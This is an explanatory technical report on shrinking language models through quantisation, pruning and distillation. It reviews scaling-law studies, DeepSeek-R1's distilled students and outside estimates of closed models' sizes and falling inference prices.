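Ayadi and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of memory is better used for more parameters or for more bits per parameter. For example, a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes the same space as a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. They tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six quantisation methods, including some with error correction, then repeated the comparison on two other model families.

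For a given amount of memory, larger models at 4 bits generally gave the best accuracy. At 3 and 2 bits the advantage usually reversed, because the rounded model's predictions moved too far from the original's for the extra parameters to make up for it. Large models tolerated 3 bits better, and in one case the 70-billion-parameter Llama was about as accurate at 3 bits as at 4. This suggests that the best number of bits could fall slightly as models grow.

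Ayadi and colleagues use "reliability" in their title to mean whether a model is more uncertain when its answer is wrong. They tested this on trivia questions with typing errors, slang, emoji and other noise. Accuracy kept rising with the total number of bits, but reliability peaked in medium-sized 4-bit models, and the largest models' uncertainty was a worse guide to whether their answers were wrong. These laws are curves fitted to the results and don't predict how a new model will perform. Most of the tests also needed only short answers, so they provide little evidence about small errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning.

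Pruning did worse than quantisation. Removing a small share of the parameters preserved accuracy but saved little. Removing half of them, either without a fixed pattern or by taking two from every group of four, noticeably reduced accuracy, though less so in larger models.

### Whether more training makes rounding more harmful

Kumar and colleagues found that overtraining may make a model harder to compress. They trained 465 models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. The loss added by rounding a finished model followed

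added loss = C × (D^γ₁ ÷ N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

where D and N are again training tokens and parameters, P is the number of bits, and the other letters are constants. Since γ₁ and γ₂ were similar, the damage depends mostly on the number of tokens per parameter. In the most extreme cases, extra training improved the original model but made the rounded one worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more training packs more information into each parameter, so each rounding error destroys more of it.

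*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantised copies of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In its formula, the loss added by quantisation becomes 3.3 times as large with ten times as much training text, and almost five times as large when going from 4 bits to 3. The paper predicted that this added loss would reach 0.2 for a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters after 17 trillion training tokens.

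For Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives an added loss of about 0.4 at 4 bits. That would lower the typical probability of each correct token by a third. This is hard to reconcile with Ayadi and colleagues' finding that 4-bit versions of the same model stayed close to the original in accuracy and predictions.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) offers an explanation based on the learning rate, which the earlier experiments changed along with the amount of data. The study examined hundreds of saved copies from six open training projects, covering models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant through about 10 trillion tokens at a steady learning rate. It rose sharply only when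 the developers lowered the rate at the end.

They then trained a 160-million-parameter model for different lengths of time, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage from rounding was similar across these runs. When they repeated part of Kumar's experiment with this schedule, the damage to the 160-million-parameter model no longer grew with the amount of training data, although the damage to a 70-million-parameter model still grew slowly. The amount of data may therefore matter, but much less than the first results suggested.

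Keeping the learning rate higher, other things being equal, reduced the damage from rounding, and so did averaging the parameters of several copies of a model. But the final reduction in learning rate also makes the model better, so developers can't simply skip it. Among SmolLM3's later training stages, the one that taught reasoning greatly increased the damage, while the one that used long texts reduced it. A developer who plans to compress a model can measure this damage during training and choose the settings accordingly.

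### How much a parameter can hold

Even the best method has to leave enough bits to store what the model knows. Kumar and colleagues treat a model trained with rounded parameters as if it had fewer of them:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The effective number of parameters is almost the same as the actual number at 16 bits, but it falls quickly at low precision. They estimate from this formula that training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. A model with four times as many parameters at 4 bits takes as much memory as the original at 16 bits, so most or all of the memory saving would disappear.

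Later studies keep the idea of effective size but change the details. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses a formula in which each additional bit adds less than the one before. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) separates rounding in a model's ordinary calculations, which acts like a loss of parameters, from rounding in the backward pass, which acts like a loss of training data. Kumar and colleagues warn that changes in model design can close much of the gap at low precision, so their 4-bit threshold is not fixed.

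Estimates of how much a model can memorise suggest a more general lower limit on model size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on artificial facts and estimated that a parameter can hold about 2 bits of knowledge. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits. By these estimates, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 2 to 3.6 GB of information. Its parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits. If the model held as much information as it could and had to keep all of it, no method could shrink the 16-bit file more than 4.4-fold on the higher estimate, or 8-fold on the lower one.

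This floor is close to the 4 bits at which losses start to rise in practice, but that may be partly a coincidence. Simple rounding wastes some of the space it uses, and a real model may not use all of its storage capacity. The floor also applies only to a model that has to keep everything it has memorised, much of which may be useless for a given job. Nobody has shown that reasoning needs the same number of bits per parameter as facts.

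### The size of the saving

Quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 cuts its memory use almost fourfold, usually with a modest loss of quality, and makes it about two and a half to three times as fast for a single user. Pruning 20% of the parameters would add at most another factor of 1.25, and less if the chip can't skip the zeros. Together the two methods save at most about a factor of five, and some models lose much more quality than others.

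If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, compressing a model by a factor of four is equivalent to about three and a half years of hardware progress. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold every year, so compression on this scale could account for less than one year of that decline.

An operator can also make this saving only once. After a model has gone from 16 bits to 4, even a perfect 1-bit version would save only another factor of four, and the experiments at 2 and 3 bits show how much quality a model can lose below 4 bits. Many estimates of AI capacity already include the reduction to 4 bits. Dean's forecast of a million superintelligent copies assumes 4-bit parameters, so quantising his model to 4 bits would not increase that number.

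## Experiments that train a small model on a large one's outputs

Distillation trains a small student model on a large teacher's outputs. It can save much more than pruning and quantisation because the student can be any size, but it can also lose much more of the teacher's ability.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token actually came next in the text. A teacher assigns a probability to every token that could have come next. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", only three words are possible, and the text continues with "cup":

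| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the actual word | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| bowl | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.08 |
| piano | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The push is the direction and relative size of the change training makes to the student's score for each word. It equals the target probability minus the student's probability. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the actual word and 0 for every other word, so "bowl" gets the same downward push as "piano". Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes "bowl" up slightly and "piano" down.

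The loss that produces these pushes is

distillation loss = −(sum over all words of teacher's probability × ln student's probability)

In the example it is 1.03. It would fall to its minimum, 0.75, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly.

Ordinary training would also teach the student that milk goes into bowls, but only after many similar sentences, some of them ending in "bowl". If the teacher's probabilities are right, training on them gives the student the same updates on average as ordinary training, with less random variation. The student also learns any errors in those probabilities.

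Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who gave the method its modern form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), also flattened the teacher's probabilities. They divided every score by a number called the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 60, 38 and 2% become 51, 40 and 9%, so the student learns more about the unlikely words. They also gave the correct answer some extra weight.

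Raising the temperature doesn't seem to help large language models, and neither does adding the ordinary training loss, which rewards the student for predicting the actual next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, found that students did best at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that adding the ordinary loss had no significant benefit. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026), from NVIDIA, found that both changes made students worse.

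### Written answers and the student's own attempts

A developer often can't get the teacher's probabilities, because companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text. The student can still train on the teacher's written answers. As with ordinary text, each position then provides only one token, but the teacher can write out its full working for questions that have no good published answer.

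A student trained on its teacher's text is unprepared for its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue text it wrote itself, which may contain an error the teacher would never have made. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues proposed a remedy in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). The student writes an attempt, the teacher scores it, and the student learns from the scores. If the student has just written that 7 × 8 is 54, the teacher's probabilities for the next few words can favour a correction. This method takes more compute because the student has to generate new text throughout training. Ghita and her colleagues decided against it partly for that reason.

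### When distillation beats ordinary training

Several developers had earlier reported that distillation gave them better models than ordinary training, while another group found that it gave worse ones. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they did the reverse.

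The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a larger one with the same loss. The results fitted

student's loss = teacher's loss + copying factor × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The copying factor depends on the teacher's loss and on how that compares with the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The other letters are constants. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. Some students ended up slightly better than their teachers, which the formula cannot reproduce because it only ever adds to the teacher's loss.

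Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on which costs the developer has to pay. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 8 billion parameters and was itself trained on 160 billion tokens. The standard approximations give these totals:

| Costs included | FLOP | Tokens of ordinary training for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 100 billion |
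| Also running the teacher on the student's text | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 370 billion |
| Also training the teacher | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6 trillion |

If a trained teacher and its predictions already exist, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training until the student's training reaches a certain length, which is longer for larger students. Beyond that length, ordinary training is better. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues therefore recommend distillation when a teacher already exists, or when the developer will also use the teacher for other students or sell access to it.

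A developer whose compute budget must cover training the teacher, running it and training the student should also choose a fairly modest-sized teacher. As the budget grows, the best teacher's size levels off slightly above the student's, because running a large teacher over all the student's text takes too much compute. Overtraining a smaller teacher takes less.

With unlimited data, distillation gives no lower loss than ordinary training of a model of the same size, so the minimum size implied by the Chinchilla formula would apply to distilled models too. Distillation can still bring a small model closer to the lowest loss possible for its size with less data. These conclusions concern the average loss on web text, and a distilled model might gain much more in one skill, such as mathematics, than its average loss suggests.

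### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

In the same experiments, improving the teacher helped the student at first but eventually harmed it. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A better teacher provides better targets, but they are harder for the student to match. Suppose the teacher's loss falls from 2.40 to 2.30, while the loss added by the student's imperfect copying rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The student's loss then rises from 2.60 to 2.65. Busbridge and colleagues found that the difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions grew with the teacher's ability in every case.

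Cho and Hariharan had already found in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) that larger or more accurate image-recognition networks did not necessarily produce better students. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) reports that the best teacher's size grew in proportion to the student's among language models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and offers this as a rule for choosing a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues regard such a rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has had the compute-optimal amount of training. In general, the best choice depends on how well the teacher and student can each learn, so a teacher trained on far more text than its student could be too good for it even if the two were the same size.

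Because of the capacity gap, better frontier models will not automatically produce better students of a fixed size. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a weaker teacher.

### Reasoning in smaller models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known test of reasoning distillation. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a large model to reason. They then trained smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples of the large model's writing. The smaller models learned only from this text.

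The table compares them with the teacher, a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four choices each, so guessing scores 25%. LiveCodeBench tests programming. All scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
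|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

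The 14-billion-parameter student came within about 13 points of the teacher on every test, with one forty-eighth of the parameters. Below that size, scores fell quickly on everything except the easier mathematics. The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, but GPT-4o was well ahead of it in science and programming. A small model can evidently learn to beat a larger one at one kind of reasoning while remaining less capable in general.

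The students save less computation than their parameter counts suggest. The 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth of the teacher's memory but only 14% less arithmetic per token, because it uses all its parameters for every token. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of the teacher's arithmetic per token. It scores 83.3% on AIME, above the teacher's single-attempt score, if it makes 64 attempts at each problem and gives its most common answer. If each attempt is as long as the teacher's, this takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by the teacher.

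The last row of the table shows why the large model was useful even to someone who only wanted a small one. DeepSeek's researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it did worse on every test than the student of the same size. The student's scores show that a model of this size can have the better reasoning skills, but the other model did not learn them from its own attempts.

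Smaller models had even more difficulty with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried it on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics worked and reached 22.3%, still far below the 55.5% of the distilled model, which started from a newer model.

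These scores may understate what the students can do, because DeepSeek did not follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which it expected could improve the students substantially. All the students had the same teacher, so the experiment didn't test whether a weaker teacher would have suited the smallest student better.

### One skill kept, general knowledge lost

In June 2026, Ghita and colleagues studied how to make a small model for one job, sorting financial news headlines into 35 categories such as lawsuits or changes of chief executive. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the students were pruned versions of it. After each round of pruning, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities on headlines, including its written reasoning.

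Macro F1, the first score below, measures agreement with the teacher's categories and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Its maximum is 1. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU and 10 on MMLU-Pro.

| Share of the teacher's size | Headlines (macro F1) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 1.00 | 83.6 | 65.5 |
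| 100%, after training on headlines | 0.85 | about 82 | 57 to 59 |
| 73% | 0.77 | 72.0 | 49.1 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 51.4 | 25.0 |
| 31% | 0.75 | 37.3 | 13.6 |
| 16% | 0.77 | 25.5 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 25.0 | 5.9 |

At 16% of the teacher's size, the model sorted headlines as well as it had at 73%, but did no better than guessing on MMLU. The smaller models were trained on more examples, which partly explains why the headline score held steady. The model lost its general knowledge because it was pruned and then retrained on only one skill, since the full-size model kept nearly all of its general knowledge after training on headlines.

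Reasoning examples also repaired some of the other damage. A model pruned to half size in one step scored 40.3 on MMLU before any distillation. Training all its layers on the category labels alone lowered the score further as the number of headlines grew. Training on the teacher's reasoning raised it, even though the reasoning was only about financial news. A label is one to three tokens long, while the reasoning can be hundreds or thousands, and Ghita and colleagues suggest that the additional tokens keep the student closer to the teacher's broader behaviour. At 16% of the original size, reasoning examples no longer helped.

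The experiment used one teacher and one classification task, and its main score measures agreement with the teacher, not accuracy. The result doesn't show that a 5-billion-parameter model is too small to hold general knowledge, since other models of that size score far above chance on MMLU after training on broad text. But an operator who distils a model on one job and tests it only on that job could easily miss the loss of its other abilities.

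### The argument that students copy only style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that cheap copies of ChatGPT had mainly learned to sound like it. Many people at the time thought the copies were nearly as good as the original. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

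The copies had learned the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. But the copies did not improve on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Raters without specialist knowledge had missed many of the copies' confident errors.

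Gudibande and colleagues had much more success with narrower imitation. Training the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised its score to 27. They concluded that a small amount of imitation mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and that starting with a better model helps more than adding imitation data. They acknowledged that better ways of collecting data might change the result.

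DeepSeek's results refute the broad claim that students learn only style. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a confident tone can't raise the score. DeepSeek used better starting models than LLaMA and trained them on a large collection of worked reasoning instead of casual conversations. The results fit Gudibande and colleagues' view that the starting model matters most, but also show that written answers can transfer much more ability than they did in that team's experiments.

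The critique is better supported on unfamiliar tasks. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues distilled small Gemma 3 models on questions that require combining several facts. With enough different examples, the students' loss fell on new questions from the same collection but stayed higher than before distillation on two other collections, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. When the students saw the same examples about 12 times, their loss on the original kind of question rose by 0.29 in the smallest model and 4.85 in the largest. With nine times as many different examples and the same total amount of training, it fell by nearly 1 in each.

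These students learned from only about 200,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about distillation on DeepSeek's scale. The results also depended on the training settings, since halving the learning rate reduced the harm to mathematics and code about tenfold. Even so, they are a reason not to judge a student only on the kind of question it was trained on.

Rare facts are a harder problem, because each one takes up space. At the estimated 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student can hold at most about 0.7 GB, and its teacher up to about 300 GB. No training method can fit all of a full teacher's knowledge into such a student. A search tool can supply many of the missing facts, but the student must still identify what to look up.

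Good scores on short questions are weak evidence that a distilled model can do long agent work. If a job takes 200 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it, a teacher that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while a student that manages 99% finishes 13%. A student that notices and corrects its errors would do better, and training on its own attempts should encourage this. DeepSeek's smaller models tend to repeat themselves in long answers, which suggests that the gap between student and teacher could also widen with length. None of the experiments in this section tested students on jobs lasting hours, so they don't show how well distilled models do this work.

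### The cost of the teacher

Distillation reduces the compute needed to use an ability much more than the compute needed to reach it for the first time. DeepSeek had to train R1 before anyone could train smaller models on its answers. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

The students had also been trained extensively before distillation. If the 800,000 examples averaged 9,000 tokens, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 uses on a competition problem, they contained about 7 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, from the same family as one of the students, on 15 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times as many. Distillation was cheap because other companies had already paid for the teacher and the students' earlier training.

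A company that has trained a teacher model far too expensive to offer to the public could still run it just long enough to generate training data for a cheaper one. At the 400,000 tokens per second that Epoch AI estimated for Kimi K2.6, one rack could generate 7 billion tokens in about five hours. If a future teacher needed 1,000 times as much rack time per token, 100 racks could generate the same amount in about two days, or three weeks if long reasoning made the work ten times slower.

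For this to work, the student must be able to learn the new ability from examples. The capacity gap and the limits on stored knowledge make that harder as the teacher becomes larger and the student smaller. DeepSeek's students learned to solve problems that people can also solve, so their success doesn't show how small a model can be and still learn abilities that no person has.

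## What released models show about size and price

Experiments show that developers can shrink models. It is harder to find out how often they do so in the products they sell, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish model sizes. Outsiders have to infer size from a model's speed, price and factual knowledge.

### The reversal after GPT-4

Until 2023, frontier models grew quickly. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion. Erdil calculated that at that pace the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024, but he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

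His strongest evidence came from open models, whose sizes are public. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks.

For closed models, Erdil worked backwards from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil assumed that an hour on an H200, an NVIDIA chip, was worth $3. At $10 per million tokens, a chip must generate 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 per second, to earn $3 an hour.

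Serving each user faster lowers each chip's total output, and with a larger model, that output becomes too low to cover the $3 at a lower speed. Erdil calculated the possible combinations of speed and cost for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it. A model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted GPT-4o's figures, allowing for some profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at 60 tokens per second, and cost $15. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic might have broken even at that speed and price with a model as large as GPT-4, but Erdil guessed a smaller size because he assumed Anthropic was charging well above its costs.

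He said the estimate for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two. The error could be larger, because his scaled-down models keep GPT-4's proportions. When many people use a model, its speed and price depend mostly on its active parameters, so a model with a smaller active share could have far more total parameters and still be as fast and cheap as GPT-4o.

Erdil attributed the shrinkage partly to overtraining, distillation and the switch to the Chinchilla recipe. He also cited reasoning models, which need to be faster because they may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees. Developers were also using more computation to generate good training text, which let them use a larger training budget without making the model larger. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but he gave no direct evidence.

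### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they know, a method that doesn't depend on chips or profit margins. A model has to store each fact somewhere in its parameters, so a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions on topics such as the founding years of museums and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models of known size, scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to convert closed models' scores into size estimates.

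These estimates are rough, with a 90% range that extends about 3.2-fold in each direction, and they are too low for models that often decline to answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at about 236 billion parameters and its predecessor Opus 4.5 at 892 billion. Li attributes the lower figure for Opus 4.8 to more frequent refusals.

GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters. That would make GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, compared with roughly nine times in Erdil's figures. Both pairs of estimates fit within Li's error range, so they don't contradict each other, but GPT-4o could have been much larger than Erdil thought.

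Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Open models did not reach GPT-4's size. DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K2.6, both from 2026, have about a trillion each, with 49 billion and 32 billion active, respectively. The largest open model in Li's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion.

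The forecast was mainly about closed models, though, and for those there are only estimates:

| Model | Li's central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 0.8 trillion | 0.3 to 2.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Grok-4 (2025) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
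| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Three of the four models from 2025 have central estimates above 1.8 trillion parameters, but that figure lies within the range for all four. The evidence for Erdil's prediction is stronger on Li's own scale, where all four score higher than GPT-4. Erdil was probably right about closed models, although nobody outside the companies can confirm it. He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation. GPT-5.5's central estimate is 2.3 times GPT-5's.

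Other outside estimates disagree about the trend in model size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimated minimum sizes from how well models remember well-known texts, and found that some developers' models grew a great deal between generations while others stayed under a strict ceiling. The market research firm Omdia, according to Cyprus Mail, says that frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021. At that rate, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2026 would correspond to one with about 1.25 trillion in 2021, when GPT-3's 175 billion was still near the top for dense models. Omdia's figure therefore depends heavily on which early models it counted.

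A model with more total parameters doesn't necessarily take more computation to run. Kimi K2.6 has 1.5 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 but does 14% less arithmetic per token.

### Why a lower price does not mean a smaller model

Anthropic's prices have fallen sharply, as these list prices per million tokens show:

| Model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | $15 | $75 |
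| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 | $20 |

Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to selected customers as Mythos 5. It says that Mythos 5 is as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better in most cases. Fable 5.1 followed in September at the same price. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on much of its work, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. If both claims are right, the price of roughly this level of performance fell about sixfold in five months. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Both companies have since released newer models, and Epoch AI reported in November that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its capabilities index.

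Prices can't establish that Opus 5.5 is a shrunken Fable. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two thirds between versions 4.1 and 4.5, but Li's central estimates of its size hardly changed, going from 847 to 892 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). That is about a third of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024, yet V4 Pro has eight times as many parameters as Erdil estimates GPT-4o has.

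Part of a model's price may be profit. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from about 38% to 70% in a year. If Fable 5 earned 70%, a million output tokens would cost Anthropic about $15, so it could sell them for $20, the price of Opus 5.5, without making the model cheaper to run. Wing VC is an investor, and the margin on a single model may be quite different from the average. But if Anthropic's margin did rise that much, thinner margins can't explain its price cuts in general.

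A company can also lower the price of a model it already sells. *The Real AI Cost War*, a newsletter article, reports that ARC Prize found no change in a model's performance after OpenAI cut its price. Keeping the cache between requests saves even more for agents. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million input tokens processed from scratch and $0.145 per million already in the cache. A step in which an agent reads 128,000 tokens and writes 1,000 therefore costs about 23 cents without the cache and 2 cents with it. Anthropic cut its charge for cached text by 75% when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

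Li's questions can show more directly whether one model descends from another. Two models trained separately almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while two versions of one model do so on 30 to 55% of the questions that both get wrong. The share was below 10% between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so these look like new training runs. It was 23% between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, which suggests that DeepSeek continued training the same model. Some comparisons rest on as few as seven questions. The test could also miss distillation, since a student model that learned only reasoning from its teacher would not necessarily pick up the teacher's mistakes about obscure facts.

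DeepSeek has documented its use of a large model as a teacher, but the leading American companies say little about how they make their cheaper models. Other developers do try to distil these companies' expensive models. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models, and when a request to Fable 5 looks like part of such an attempt, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

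### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Buyers may not care whether a cheap model is a copy if it does the same work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford University's AI Index on the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, which fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

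These prices are per token, which can mislead because a newer model may write many more tokens to reach the same score. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI therefore estimated the cost per question in *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026). For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Epoch AI summarised the result as a 13-fold fall in cost per question each year.

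Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that an OpenAI model of January 2025 needed $0.30 per question to get 81% right on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The average decline across the five tests was less steep. The cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reached it, but only 32% a quarter (5-fold a year) two years later. If the decline slows steadily between those two rates, a new level of performance becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years.

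Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also counted all the tokens. They combined test results with old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

ln(cost of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

where a, b and c are constants and performance is a transformed version of the score. The constant c gives the change in cost over time at equal performance. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer would have had little reason to choose the others. On science and mathematics, costs fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The result for programming was similar but much less certain, as it came from only 19 models. When they included every model, the falls were almost a factor of two smaller.

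In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) reports a far slower decline. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and matched it with thousands of list prices. The price per token at a given capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The central estimate ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability measure and which benchmarks he trusted.

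| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | Cheapest model at a given score, per token | 2023 to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, second estimate | Cheapest model at a given score, per question | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | All listed models, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

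Zhu's figure is lower partly because he included models that few people would still choose. Companies rarely change a model's price after launch. The prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, and the average price of all models on sale rose slightly. The savings came when a company launched a better model for about the price of an old one and kept selling the old one. Someone who always switches to the best deal therefore gains much more than someone who keeps using the same model.

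But this doesn't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a given capability, the price still fell just 37% to 57% a year. His results also vary widely with the sample. For 56 models with usage data, prices in 2025 fell sevenfold, or 21-fold when he gave popular models more weight. The overall index did not fall between January and July 2026.

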